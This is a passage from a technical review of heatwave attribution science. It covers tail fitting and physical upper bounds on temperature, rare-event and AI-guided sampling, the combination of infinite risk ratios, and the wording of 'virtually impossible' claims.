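A Dutch example shows how attribution researchers normally use the phrase "virtually impossible". Van Oldenborgh and colleagues estimate that the 37.5 °C reached at De Bilt on 27 July 2019 had a return period of about 30 years in the climate of 2019. In the climate of 1900, their best fit makes it "virtually impossible", and the confidence interval gives a return period of at least 15,000 years. The De Bilt fit thus rules out the event only in the counterfactual climate. In the Pacific Northwest, the standard fit ruled out the 2021 heatwave in both climates, so Philip and colleagues had to change the fit before they could compare the two.

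Even then, the observations alone do not support the phrase. If p1 is 1 in 1,000 and the risk ratio could be as low as 3.2, the heatwave might have had a return period of only 3,200 years without warming. Much of the uncertainty comes from the shape parameter, whose 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 0. The next table gives the risk ratio for three shapes within that interval, with a scale of 1.7 °C and a shift of 3.1 °C:

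| Shape | Ratio if the event is 1 in 100 today | If 1 in 1,000 | If 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| −0.1 | 30 | 90 | 460 |
| −0.2 | 230,000 | infinite | infinite |

Philip and colleagues write that their general conclusion does not depend strongly on the exact return period. That holds for a shape parameter of −0.2, but with −0.1, a 1-in-100-year event today would have had a return period of about 3,000 years without warming, which is rare but not virtually impossible. With an exponential tail, the heatwave would have been only six times rarer without warming. The heavy tail that *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* reports for Portland would make this ratio smaller still. *Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023), a spatial reanalysis, also weakens the case for a low endpoint, because pooling stations raised the estimated endpoints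 above more than 96% of the 2021 temperatures.

The claim therefore rests mainly on the climate models, whose larger samples give more precise shape parameters, mostly near −0.2. With a ratio of at least 150, a return period of 1,000 years becomes at least 150,000 years, and most people would call an event that rare virtually impossible. But Bercos-Hickey and colleagues have low confidence in this step, because it is unclear whether global models reproduce the weather behind the heatwave even when they produce heat as extreme. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues are less strict. They advise against best estimates when models misrepresent the variability of heat, but still allow cautious lower bounds.

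The change in intensity is less sensitive to the tail. Bercos-Hickey and colleagues estimated it without fitting a distribution. They simulated late June 2021 ten times in each of two regional weather models, then repeated the simulations after removing human-caused warming from the starting conditions and from the air flowing into the region. Over the four hottest days, warming added about 1.0 °C in one model and 0.8 °C in the other. This method holds the weather pattern fixed, so it cannot show whether warming made that pattern more likely.

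Both values are below the 1.2 to 2.8 °C that Philip and colleagues reported. Part of the gap may arise because the regional simulations removed 0.8 °C of global warming, while the earlier study removed 1.2 °C. Scaling the regional results in proportion would give roughly 1.2 to 1.5 °C.

Even the larger central estimate of the warming, 2 °C, accounts for only part of the margin by which the heatwave broke the record. Without that warming, the same heatwave would have reached about 37.7 °C, still 3.7 °C above the old record and 2.2 °C above the endpoint of the fit that excludes 2021.

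## Bringing more information to the tail

The fit that ruled out the 2021 heatwave in both climates used only 71 values, one regional average for each year from 1950 to 2020. Researchers can use more information than this. Hundreds of weather stations recorded the same summers, atmospheric physics limits how hot the surface can get in a given weather pattern, and modellers can steer simulations towards extreme heat instead of waiting for it to occur by chance.

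### Fitting hundreds of stations together

Zhang and colleagues took the temperature of the hottest summer day of each year from 1950 to 2020 at 438 stations in the north-western United States, leaving out 2021. They compared four versions of the GEV model, each adding something to the one before. The fits were Bayesian, so they gave a range of plausible values for each station's endpoint, and the researchers checked whether the median of that range was above the temperature reached in 2021.

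| What the model includes | Stations where 2021 exceeded the median endpoint |
|---|---|
| Each station alone, with greenhouse gases | 38% |
| Adds drought, El Niño and urban growth | 28% |
| Adds similarity between neighbouring stations | 10.3% |
| Adds heatwaves that affect many stations at once | 3.4% |

The biggest improvement comes from the third row. A single station has at most 71 yearly maxima, and fits to such short records tend to make the shape parameter too negative. In the joint model, the parameters vary smoothly across the map and with features such as elevation, rainfall and distance from the coast. If a station happened to miss the worst heat of the past 71 years but nearby stations recorded it, the joint model therefore gives that station a longer tail. Pooling also corrects errors in the other direction. Many coastal stations had a positive shape parameter when fitted alone,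 which means no endpoint. In the joint model their shape parameter is slightly negative, which gives them a finite but very high endpoint.

The last row addresses dependence between stations. If one heatwave sets the yearly maximum at 50 stations, the 50 readings come from a single event, and a model that treats them as independent overstates the evidence about the tail. Zhang and colleagues added a copula, which describes the dependence between stations' extremes separately from the distribution at each station. Like the Huser–Wadsworth model, it lets the data determine whether this dependence disappears far out in the tail, and in their data it does.

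The full model's 3.4% also depends a good deal on a crude variable, which records only whether a station's surroundings had passed 200 homes per square mile. Without it, the figure rises to 9.4%.

The test based on median endpoints is easy to pass, since a distribution with no endpoint would pass it at every station. The researchers also built the model after the heatwave, knowing which temperatures it had to reach, although they kept those temperatures out of the data. But the improvement from 38% to 3.4% is large, and at every station the 95% interval for the endpoint includes the 2021 temperature. These results weaken the argument that, because earlier fits excluded the heatwave, it must have come from a different population.

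To estimate the human contribution, Zhang and colleagues compared greenhouse gas levels in 2021 with those in 1950, keeping drought, El Niño and urban growth as they were in 2021. The higher levels raised the endpoints by more than 3 °C at most stations in Oregon and made the 2021 temperature at least three times more likely at most locations. Some risk ratios are still infinite, and about 7% are undefined because both median probabilities are zero. The ratio is below 1 at a few stations, though seldom significantly.

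The comparison leaves out warming before 1950 and any effect of warming on drought, so it may understate the human influence. Some local estimates are also hard to believe. The model attributes about 8 °C of extra heat in Oregon's Willamette Valley to greenhouse gases, whereas Philip and colleagues estimated 2 °C for their region.

The remaining probabilities are surprisingly high. They are generally between 0.05 and 0.3 per summer in the factual climate, and mostly below 0.1 and often below 0.01 in the counterfactual climate. These figures are not directly comparable with the 1,000-year return period for the regional average, because they apply to single stations, including some in Nevada and California where the heat was unremarkable, and are conditional on the severe drought of 2021. Even so, a chance of 1 in 20 or more seems high for temperatures that broke long-standing records by several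 degrees.

All 438 station records cover the same 71 years, so using more stations does not add more summers. If a certain kind of heatwave never occurred in the region during that time, none of the records contains it. The study also includes no Canadian stations, because suitably corrected data were lacking, even though the heatwave was centred on British Columbia.

### A limit set by rising air

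A physical limit does not depend on what the stations happened to record. Zhang and Boos (2023), in *An upper bound for extreme temperatures over midlatitude land*, derived one from the tendency of hot air to rise:

1. During a heatwave, large-scale weather sets the temperature of the air about 5.5 km up, where the pressure is 500 hPa, half its value at sea level.
2. The sun heats the ground, which heats the air just above it. As long as this air would be colder than its surroundings if lifted to 500 hPa, it stays where it is and goes on warming.
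3. Once it is warm or moist enough to keep rising, it forms clouds and rain, which cool the surface and end the heatwave.

Step 2 can be written as an inequality for the surface air temperature T_s:

T_s ≤ T_500 + (g/c_p)(z_500 − z_s) + (L/c_p)(q_500 − q_s)

T_500 is the temperature at 500 hPa, and z_500 and z_s are the heights of that level and of the ground. The factor g/c_p (gravity divided by the heat capacity of air) is 9.8 °C per kilometre, the rate at which dry air cools as it rises. In the last term, q_s is the amount of water vapour in the surface air and q_500 is the most that air at 500 hPa could hold. Condensing vapour releases heat, so each extra gram of vapour per kilogram of surface air lowers the limit by about 2.5 °C.

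On 29 June 2021, T_500 over the Pacific Northwest reached 268.2 K, or about −5 °C. At sea level the height term adds about 57 °C, which gives 52 to 53 °C before the moisture term. With that term included, the limit is about 46 °C if the surface air holds 8 grams of vapour per kilogram and about 66 °C if it is completely dry, the case Zhang and Boos use as their general upper bound.

Several observations support the mechanism. Zhang and Boos looked at the hottest day of 2010 for every place on land between 40°N and 65°N. On average, the air was most unstable on that day, rain peaked the day after, and the temperature fell faster than it had risen. In data for 2001 to 2021, few surface temperatures exceeded the bound.

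The theory also explains much of the margin by which 2021 broke the record. On the region's previous record day, 22 July 2006, T_500 was 2.2 °C lower than in 2021. That difference raises the limit by 4.5 °C, and the surface record rose by 5 °C. The air several kilometres up was unusually warm, but the soil did not need to be exceptionally dry, and no new process had to take over at the surface.

Under typical conditions, the limit rises by 1.86 °C for each degree of warming at 500 hPa. Zhang and Boos estimate that the limit should rise about twice as fast as the global average temperature. The 1.2 °C of global warming since the late nineteenth century would therefore have raised it by about 2.4 °C. Temperatures between the old and new limits would be possible now but physically impossible in the counterfactual climate. This holds only for the same upper-air weather pattern, because a stronger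 high-pressure system can raise T_500, and with it the limit, in either climate.

### Disputes over the limit

Nicolas and Hotz (2026), in *Dry and moist convective upper bounds for near-surface temperatures*, argue that the moisture term can only lower the limit. If the surface air is very dry, it can rise past 500 hPa without any vapour condensing, so condensation cannot determine whether it is buoyant there. The highest limit is then the dry one, 52 to 53 °C for the 2021 example instead of 66 °C. Zhang and Boos told them that the higher bound applies if the air forms clouds only above 500 hPa. That reading requires the layer of air stirred by surface heating to stay below 500 hPa, but Nicolas and Hotz found that the layer reached 500 hPa or higher in nearly all cases above the dry limit.

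Real temperatures sometimes exceed the dry limit, in places by more than 5 °C. This happens in arid regions, mainly on high ground such as the plateaus of the western United States, where the heated layer can be extremely deep and the air just above the ground much hotter than the air higher in that layer. About 0.6% of the summer data for mid-latitude land is above the limit. Past heatwaves have also locally exceeded the moist limit by more than 5 °C, which can happen when rising air mixes with drier air or when a warm layer overhead holds it down.

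The dispute affects advice to cities. In *Maximal reachable temperatures for Western Europe in current climate*, Noyelle, Zhang and Yiou (2023) asked how hot the heatwave of 25 July 2019 could have become. Completely dry air is unrealistic where there is so much vegetation and surface water, so they used the lowest summer humidity at each place since 1940. They concluded that temperatures above 50 °C could not be ruled out in most urban areas, compared with the station record of 42.6 °C set in Paris that day. Nicolas and Hotz point out that the error ranges for these cities extend above 54 °C, while the dry limit under the same upper-air conditions is about 50.5 °C. They do not rule out 50 °C, but it would require a much deeper layer of heated air than any in the cities' recent records.

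Even a correct upper limit on temperature does not give the probability of reaching it. Noyelle and colleagues call the limit a heatwave's potential, because the weather may change before the surface reaches it. *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves* (2024) likewise notes that physical limits generally describe idealised conditions that may rarely occur.

### Using the limit in the fit

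The physical limit can still improve a probability estimate if it replaces the endpoint that would otherwise be estimated from the data. Fixing the endpoint at this limit, B, makes the location μ = B + σ/ξ, so only the scale σ and shape ξ remain to be estimated from the yearly maxima.

*Integration of physical bound constraints to alleviate shortcomings of statistical models*, a 2024 study led by Noyelle, tested this kind of constraint with a large climate model ensemble. The physical limits were 3 to 8 °C higher than the endpoints of ordinary fits. Imposing these limits on the fits reduced the underestimation of tail risks without worsening the fit to ordinary yearly maxima.

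Moving the endpoint by a few degrees can change the risk ratio a lot. In the earlier table of shape parameters, moving today's endpoint from 38.5 to 41.3 °C cut the ratio at 36 °C from 3,100 to 23, and moving it to 47 °C cut the ratio to 7. The scale would also change in a real fit, but a disagreement about the physical limit like that between 52 and 66 °C can still matter. A limit that is too high makes the tail too long and the risk ratio too small.

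The limit also needs an estimate of how warm the upper air can get. In a conference talk, *Modeling Earth-surface temperature extremes with physics-informed upper bounds*, Leterrier (2025) fits separate GEV distributions to the yearly extremes of T_500, of the height of the 500 hPa level, and of the dryness of the surface air, then puts the three endpoints into the formula. No temperature in 31 climate model runs covering 1850 to 2059 exceeded the resulting limit. But the method still relies on statistical endpoints, now for the upper air and humidity, and it assumes that all three extremes could occur together. It is therefore more useful for worst-case planning than for estimating p0.

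### Making rare events common

Climate models can simulate more summers, but ordinary simulation uses nearly all its computing time on unremarkable ones. Importance sampling avoids this by sampling from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then correcting for the alteration.

Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the altered distribution makes every outcome in which it occurs 500 times more likely. The event then happens half the time. Each occurrence is weighted by 1/500, so the estimate is 0.5 × 1/500 = 1/1,000. The correction is exact as long as one knows how much more likely each outcome has become.

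Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet (2017), in *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models*, show how much sampling from an altered distribution can reduce the sample size needed. Estimating a probability of 1% to within 1% of its value takes about a million ordinary samples, but only about 10,000 if the event is common in the altered distribution. The reduction is greater for rarer events.

No one can simply tell a climate model to produce hot summers 500 times more often. Ragone and colleagues achieved the same effect by selecting among runs while they were in progress:

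1. Start several hundred runs from independent weather conditions.
2. After a fixed interval, stop them all and score each by how hot Europe has been during the interval.
3. Discard the runs with low scores and make copies of those with high scores. Change each copy very slightly so that its weather will diverge from the original's.
4. Continue the runs and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the period.
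5. Give each final run a weight that undoes the selection.

If S is the run's temperature anomaly added up over the whole period, this selection makes a run more common by a factor of exp(kS)/Z. The researcher chooses k, and a larger k favours hotter runs. The algorithm calculates Z, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The estimated probability of passing a threshold is then

p ≈ (1/N) × the sum of Z·exp(−kS) over the runs that pass it

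where N is the number of runs. The hottest runs have the smallest weights, because the selection favoured them most.

Ragone and colleagues applied this to average temperatures in Europe over 90 days. In an ordinary 1,000-year simulation, only one such period was more than 2 °C above normal. The algorithm produced several hundred in less computing time. They used six experiments, each taking about as much computing time as 182 simulated years, to estimate return periods of up to one to ten million years. For return periods of 10 to 300 years, which could be checked against the ordinary simulation, the two methods agreed well.

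Those return periods come from a simplified model with no daily or seasonal cycle. *Rare event algorithm study of extreme warm summers and heat waves* (2020) applies the same method to a model that has both. The European Geosciences Union post *Evolution of the dynamics of centennial hot summers in Western Europe* (2025) describes using it to study how once-a-century summers change with the climate. Unlike a fitted curve, the algorithm also produces the weather that leads to each extreme, which researchers can check for physical errors.

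### When today's heat predicts little

The method depends on a good score. Current heat is a useful guide to a 90-day average, because the hot days so far already count toward the average. It is a poor guide to a week-long heatwave a month away. The high-pressure system that will cause the heatwave may not have formed yet, so the algorithm can discard the runs that would have produced it.

In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) replaced this score with a forecast. They trained an AI weather model on 100 years of output from a climate model. At each selection step, the AI model forecast how hot each run would be on the target date, and the algorithm copied the runs with the hottest forecasts. The climate model still simulated all the weather, so forecasting errors made the selection less efficient but did not bias the probabilities.

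They tested week-long heatwaves over France and the US Midwest against 50,000 ordinary runs, a number they could afford only because the climate model was fairly simple:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| 400 ordinary runs | Accurate for return periods up to about 50 years |
| 400 runs, selected by current heat | Falsely suggests an upper limit beyond about 100 years |
| 400 runs, selected by AI forecast | Accurate up to 50,000 years |
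| Tail fitted to 400 ordinary runs | Range includes the right answer, but is up to four times wider |
| 50,000 runs of the AI model alone | Wrong even for return periods of decades |

The second row shows a risk for attribution studies, that a poor selection rule can produce an apparent endpoint just as a short record can. Here, only the larger ensemble revealed that the endpoint was false.

At a return period of 10,000 years, the forecast-based method was generally more than 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation, though for France the gain in precision was closer to tenfold. If p0 is 1 in 20,000, 400 ordinary counterfactual runs will almost always contain no such event, but the forecast-based method could estimate the probability with an ensemble of the same size. Running it in both climates would give a finite risk ratio where counting events in ordinary runs gives infinity. Lancelin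 and colleagues have so far tested it only in an unchanging climate, and they did not examine whether the model's heatwaves are as frequent as real ones.

### Showing that an event can happen

Ensemble boosting is similar to these algorithms but simpler, and Fischer and colleagues used it in *Storylines for unprecedented heatwaves based on ensemble boosting*. Researchers pick an extreme heatwave from an existing ensemble and restart the model many times from shortly before it, with tiny changes to the starting conditions. Some of the new runs may be hotter than the original. If one exceeds a fitted endpoint, that endpoint is too low for the model's climate.

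If 2% of restarted runs pass a threshold, that is the probability of passing it given the weather at the restart, not the yearly probability. Calculating the yearly probability also requires knowing how often such weather occurs and adding the contributions of all other starting points, including unremarkable ones. According to Lancelin and colleagues, researchers have recently extended boosting toward estimating yearly probabilities by treating it as a cloning algorithm with a single selection step.

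AI weather models can produce enormous numbers of runs directly. *Extremes on Rewind* (Lin, Chien and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier "huge ensemble" of 15-day forecasts, with 7,424 started on each of 92 days, or about 683,000 in all. The share of forecasts in which an event occurs gives its probability, but only for the weather on those starting days and only if the AI model gets the frequency of extremes right. Its training data contain few of the most extreme events, and the last row of the table above shows how wrong an AI model can get that frequency.

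Lin and colleagues' AI model generates 66 hours of weather at once instead of stepping forward in time, so they could fix the final state and have the model fill in the preceding hours. They generated 1,000 possible histories of the 2021 heatwave, all ending in the conditions observed on 28 June. They did the same for two hurricanes. Of 1,000 histories ending with Hurricane Ian's landfall in South Carolina in 2022, 848 crossed Florida first, as the real storm did, and 99 missed the state entirely.

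This avoids searching through a huge ensemble for the few runs that contain the event. But because every history contains the event by design, the method can't be used to estimate how often it occurs. It also doesn't prove that the event could have arisen in those ways. All 1,000 histories of the heatwave began 0.4 to 5.8 °C warmer than the real weather and stayed warm, whereas the actual heat built up quickly. The model has no soil moisture, and its winds became inconsistent with its pressure patterns further from the fixed state.

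The researchers also gave the model impossible tasks. When they asked it to connect the Texas heatwave of August 2011 to the Texas freeze of February 2021 within 66 hours, it generated a sequence with no sign that anything was wrong. Lin and colleagues therefore want to restart a physics-based model from the generated histories and check whether it reaches the observed event. They also suggest that researchers may one day be able to assign probabilities to the histories by combining the method with new ways of estimating likelihoods from AI models.

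## Combining and reporting infinite ratios

An attribution study usually produces one risk ratio for each observational dataset and one for each climate model, and for extreme heat some of these ratios are often infinite. The researchers must then combine the estimates into one result, a step called synthesis, and describe that result in words.

*Formally combining different lines of evidence in extreme-event attribution* (Otto, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) describes how World Weather Attribution does this, using a method the group developed over eight years and more than 50 rapid studies.

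### A weighted average of logarithms

Averaging the ratios themselves would let the largest dominate. The average of 2 and 200 is 101, for example. World Weather Attribution therefore averages the logarithms, which gives 20 in this case. The synthesis has three steps:

1. Take a plain average of the log ratios from the observational datasets. These datasets all describe the same weather, so adding another does little to reduce the sampling error. The uncertainty of the average combines this sampling error with the disagreement between datasets.
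2. Take a weighted average of the log ratios from the climate models, with weight 1/(σ² + τ²) for each model. Here σ is the model's own sampling error, estimated from the width of its bootstrap interval, and τ is any disagreement between models that sampling error cannot explain.
3. Combine the two averages, weighting each by the inverse square of the width of its 95% interval. If one interval is half as wide as the other, it counts four times as much.

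Observations usually have wide intervals because the records are short. Giving them the same weight as the models would often produce a result that is not statistically significant. Otto and colleagues worry that missing a real effect could create a false sense of security, so they prefer the weighted average. But its interval can be too narrow when the models share a flaw, so they also calculate an equally weighted average and use judgement to choose between them. For the heavy rain that flooded the Seine basin in 2016, models and observations agreed well. The team used the weighted average, which indicated that the probability had risen by at least 40% and had probably more than doubled. If models and observations clearly contradict each other, as they did for a European windstorm, the team does not combine them.

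Infinite values break this calculation. If a source has an infinite upper bound, its interval is infinitely wide and its weight is zero. Suppose source A gives a ratio of 10, with an interval from 2 to 50, while source B gives 100, with a lower bound of 10 and an infinite upper bound. B then counts for nothing and the combined ratio is 10, although B is the source that points to the larger effect. To keep B in the average, someone has to give it a finite upper bound:

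| Upper bound given to B | B's share of the weight | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 21 |
| 10,000 | 18% | 15 |
| 100,000 | 11% | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 7% | 12 |
| infinite | 0 | 10 |

A higher upper bound for B lowers the combined ratio because a wider interval gets a smaller weight. If B's best estimate were also infinite, the average would not exist.

### Replacing infinity with a number

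In earlier studies, including the one on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, the team replaced infinite upper bounds with 10,000. When the best estimate or the lower bound was also infinite, they replaced it with 9,999 or 9,998, respectively. Otto and colleagues call the choice of 10,000 arbitrary. It did little harm when only a few upper bounds were infinite, but it distorts the weights when more of them are.

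The distortion can go in either direction. In the example, an upper bound of 10,000 gives B a wide interval and a small weight. But if a model has a best estimate of 5,000 and a lower bound of 1,000, an upper bound of 10,000 gives it an interval that spans only a factor of 10. That is less than A's factor of 25, so the model gets more weight than A even though its true upper bound is infinite. A model with three infinite values gets an interval from 9,998 to 10,000, as if its ratio were known almost exactly. Only the τ² term in step 2 prevents such a model from dominating the average.

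The newer rule bases the replacement on the model's own lower bound. On the log scale,

upper bound = best estimate + 3 × (best estimate − lower bound)

For source B, the best estimate of 100 is 10 times the lower bound, so the new upper bound is 100 × 10³, or 100,000. On a logarithmic scale, this interval is twice as wide as one that extends equally far on both sides of the best estimate. Otto and colleagues write that this halves the model's weight. Under their formula, it reduces the weight to a quarter if τ is zero, because the weight is then inversely proportional to the square of the width.

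If a model's best estimate is infinite, the team replaces it with the highest finite upper bound among the other models. If the lower bound is also infinite, the team replaces that bound with the highest best estimate among the other models. A model's substitute values can therefore change when the team adds or removes another model.

The lower bound is about two standard deviations below the best estimate, so the new upper bound is about six above it. Otto and colleagues chose six because engineers commonly use it to mark a virtually impossible risk. The analogy is weak because the standard deviation here measures uncertainty about the ratio, not how much the weather varies, so a distance of six standard deviations does not measure how likely the event is.

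They tried both rules on a 2023 heatwave in Madagascar:

| Replacement rule | Combined ratio | 95% interval | Upper bound with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,920 | 860 to 30,000 | 497,000 |
| Three times the lower half-width | 3,660 | 906 to 199,000 | 431,000 |

The paper describes the weighted interval under the new rule as slightly narrower, but in the printed numbers it is much wider, with an upper end more than six times as high. Otto and colleagues prefer the new rule because it keeps the relative weights closer to the models' actual results. But they consider all such rules about equally arbitrary, and say the exact numbers are "meaningless" when ratios approach infinity. The team needs the replacement values only to draw a chart and calculate a synthesis. Otto and colleagues write that the conclusion should state that the event is too rare to quantify in the counterfactual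 climate.

They reported only the lower bound for Madagascar. Changing the rule moved the lower bound by about 5% and the upper bound by more than 500%, which supports that choice. This does not show that either lower bound, 860 or 906, is right, because the observations and the models disagreed by orders of magnitude.

### Combining distributions instead of ratios

Haufs and colleagues found that this method's intervals are too wide even when every ratio is finite. Most of the excess width comes from the climate models. If ten independent models each have an error variance of v, their average has a variance of v/10. Otto and colleagues' formula gives v instead, which makes the interval about 3.2 times too wide. In a test with three models that all gave an estimate of 5 and an interval from 4 to 15, the combined interval was no narrower than a single model's.

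The observational step also overstates the uncertainty, and the final step doubles the variance, which widens the interval by another 41%. Because the interval widths determine the weights of the observations and the models, these errors affect the best estimate too.

Haufs and colleagues propose a modified version that removes most of this excess. Their correction assumes that the models' errors are independent, but real climate models can share flaws. The original, wider intervals may therefore give some accidental protection against shared errors.

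They also propose a method that averages the parameters of the fitted distributions (location, scale, shape and warming trend) across sources, then calculates one ratio from the combined distribution. The averaging accounts for correlations between errors in different parameters.

Averaging the parameters instead of the ratios avoids most infinities because the parameters are finite even when the ratio is not. In the earlier example with a threshold of 36 °C, a shape of −0.15 gives a ratio of 23 and a shape of −0.25 gives infinity. The average of those two ratios is infinite, but the average shape is −0.20, which gives a ratio of 3,100. The result would still be infinite if the shapes were −0.20 and −0.25, because their average would put the counterfactual endpoint below 36 °C.

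Haufs and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 artificial studies of extreme rainfall, each with two observational datasets of 75 and 50 years and ten climate models. The event had a true yearly probability of about 1 in 280 in the factual climate and 1 in 710 in the counterfactual one, so the true risk ratio was about 2.6. The true shape parameter was positive, so rainfall had no upper limit.

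Yet in 39.2% of the studies the combined observations had an infinite upper bound, so the original method gave them no weight. For individual climate models with only one 75-year run each, about 25% of the upper bounds and 1% of the best estimates were also infinite. With four or more runs, fewer than 1% of the upper bounds were infinite. A short record alone can thus make the upper bound infinite, even if warming has less than tripled the event's probability.

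| Method | How often the 95% interval contained the truth | Typical upper end divided by lower end | Mean squared error of the log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 22 | 0.051 |
| Modified | 92.0% | 2.1 | 0.033 |
| Modified, using an equally rare event in each model | 91.4% | 1.9 | 0.029 |
| Combined parameters | 94.3% | 2.3 | 0.032 |

The original intervals always contained the true ratio, but they were so wide that they could easily include 1 (no effect) as well. Combining parameters gave by far the smallest bias. Its coverage was also the closest to 95% when its intervals were calculated in the more elaborate of two ways, but only 87.9% with the simpler way. The modified method with equally rare events had the smallest overall error, so no method was best on every measure.

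The test somewhat favours the parameter method, because the artificial data came from the same family of distributions the method assumes. If every source departed from that family in the same way, the method would not detect it. The test also used rain with a heavy tail, so the results may not carry over to heat, where the ratio is far more sensitive to the shape of the tail.

The choice of method also matters for real events. Storm Boris caused severe floods in central Europe in September 2024 and killed at least 27 people. Haufs and colleagues analysed its four-day rainfall with two observational datasets and ten climate models, using a counterfactual climate 1.3 °C cooler than today's. Converted from logarithms, their results are:

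| Method | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.5 to 9.4 |
| Modified | 1.8 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Combined parameters | 2.5 | 1.3 to 11 |

From the same data, a study using the original method would report no significant effect of warming, while a study using either of the other methods would report that warming made such rainfall at least 1.3 times as likely. The evidence comes mostly from the climate models, since the observations alone were inconclusive under every method.

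Otto and colleagues suggest a Bayesian synthesis as the next step, following Robin and Ribes. Climate models would supply a prior for the distribution's parameters, and observations would update it. Otto and colleagues consider this more elegant than their own method but less transparent.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

The fraction of attributable risk (FAR) stays finite but levels off near 1 as the risk ratio grows. A risk ratio of 150 gives a FAR of 0.993, a ratio of 10,000 gives 0.9999, and an infinite ratio gives 1. The two upper bounds for Madagascar, 30,000 and 199,000, both give a FAR that rounds to 1.0000.

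For some purposes this loss of detail does not matter. A civil court asks whether the harm would more likely than not have been avoided without the defendant's action, which corresponds to a FAR above 0.5, or a risk ratio above 2. A lower bound of 150 is far above that threshold, so the court does not need to know whether the true ratio is 1,000 or infinite.

*Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) connects the FAR to a formal theory of causation. It distinguishes two ways emissions can cause an event. A necessary cause is one without which the event would not have happened, and a sufficient cause is one that always brings it about. If someone fires a gun in an apparently empty place and hits a person a kilometre away, the shot was necessary for the injury but far from sufficient, because such a shot almost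 always misses.

They define a probability for each:

probability of necessary causation (PN) = 1 − p0/p1

probability of sufficient causation (PS) = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0)

PN is the chance that an event that did happen would not have happened without warming. PS is the chance that warming would have produced the event in a case where there was no warming and no event. PN has the same formula as the FAR. The formulas for PN and PS assume that warming never prevents an event that would otherwise have occurred. Without that assumption they give lower bounds, so a FAR near 1 still means that PN is near 1.

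When p0 is zero, PN is 1 and PS equals p1. An infinite risk ratio can therefore go with a very small probability of sufficient causation:

| Event | p1 | p0 | Risk ratio | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European summer of 2003 | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.0072 |
| 1 in 1,000 years today, impossible without warming | 0.001 | 0 | infinite | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10 years today, impossible without warming | 0.1 | 0 | infinite | 1 | 0.1 |
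| Mild threshold, often passed in both climates | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.47 | 0.9 |

Hannart and colleagues picked the probabilities for 2003 as illustrative values from the wide ranges in the study by Stott and colleagues. They conclude that emissions were very likely a necessary cause of that summer's heat but almost certainly not a sufficient one. This pattern is typical of rare events and is reversed for common ones, as in the last row.

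The two events in the middle rows have the same infinite ratio, but a city would prepare for them very differently. A court deciding who is to blame for past damage needs PN. A planner estimating the cost of letting emissions continue needs PS, because that cost depends on how often the event will now occur. The planner needs both PS and PN to estimate the benefit of cutting emissions.

The answer also depends on the length of the period. Using the same yearly probabilities, Hannart and colleagues estimated that the chance of at least one summer like 2003 in 200 years is 0.80 with emissions and about 0.15 without, so PN and PS are both about 0.8. Emissions then appear to be both a necessary and a sufficient cause. But the calculation assumes that all 200 years were as warm as 2003, which overstates PS.

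The distinction helps explain why people disagree about the wording. Saying that a heatwave was impossible without climate change means that PN is 1, but some listeners will hear a claim about PS, that climate change was enough to produce the heatwave. Hannart and colleagues also criticise the opposite habit of saying that emissions did not cause an event and only made it more likely, which they consider too cautious and possibly wrong when PN is close to 1.

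### Bounds, degrees and other ways to report

A lower bound such as "at least 150 times" is the most direct replacement for an infinite ratio. It is steadier than the best estimate, and the Madagascar comparison suggests that it depends less on how researchers replace infinities. But, as with counts, it reflects the amount of data as well as the strength of the human influence, and readers may mistake it for the best estimate. Its reliability also depends on the synthesis. For Storm Boris, the choice of method moved the bound from 0.5 to 1.3, crossing 1, the value that means no effect.

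The change in intensity stays finite, and under the shift model it is the same for every threshold. Otto and colleagues generally find it more reliable than the risk ratio. However, an error in the warming trend directly affects it, and it gives little information about frequency. In the earlier example, a shift of 2 °C gives a risk ratio of 3.2 with an exponential tail and an infinite ratio with a bounded one. Two degrees can also seem trivial to readers who don't know how much harm the last two degrees of a heatwave can do.

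Researchers can describe that harm directly. In *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, Barnes, Masselot and colleagues estimate that heat caused 50,391 excess deaths in 854 European cities from June to August 2026, and that about two thirds were due to human-caused warming. A death count is finite however rare the heat was. This estimate covers the whole summer rather than one extreme, and it also requires estimating how mortality depends on temperature in each city and age group.

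Another option is to compare today's climate with a more recent one. In the earlier example, a counterfactual climate 2 °C cooler gives a ratio of 3,100 at 36 °C, while one 1 °C cooler gives about 13. A comparison with 2003 can therefore give a usable number when one with the nineteenth century gives infinity. But like the Heathrow figures, such a ratio leaves out the earlier warming.

For a large set of events, the median risk ratio is useful because it stays finite as long as fewer than half the ratios are infinite. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (2025) reports that climate change made the median heatwave about 20 times more likely in 2000–2009 and about 200 times more likely in 2010–2019. It describes a quarter of its 213 heatwaves as virtually impossible without climate change.

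"Virtually impossible" avoids false precision and fits Otto and colleagues' advice to say that an event is too rare to quantify. But researchers have not agreed how low a probability must be before they use the phrase. It described a return period of at least 15,000 years at De Bilt and at least 150,000 years in the Pacific Northwest. It also leaves out p1, so it can describe a heatwave that is still very rare or one that is now common. For example, the Irish Times' *Europe’s heatwaves ‘virtually impossible without climate change’* (2023) reports on the heat of July 2023, which World Weather Attribution expected to recur about every 15 years in North America, 10 in southern Europe and 5 in China.

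These options answer different questions, so a study can report several. In *The need for multi-method extreme event attribution*, Thompson, Ermis and Athanase (2026) call for combining results from different methods and stating which question each method can answer and its limits.

### The wording of "impossible" claims

Scientists made even stronger claims before "virtually impossible" became common. The American Meteorological Society's volume on 2016 was the first in its yearly collection of attribution studies to include findings that an event could not have happened without human-caused warming. One such event was that year's record global temperature, a relatively easy case because averaging over the whole globe removes most of the natural variability. Imada and colleagues then made the same claim about a regional heatwave in the title of their 2019 paper on the July 2018 heat in Japan.

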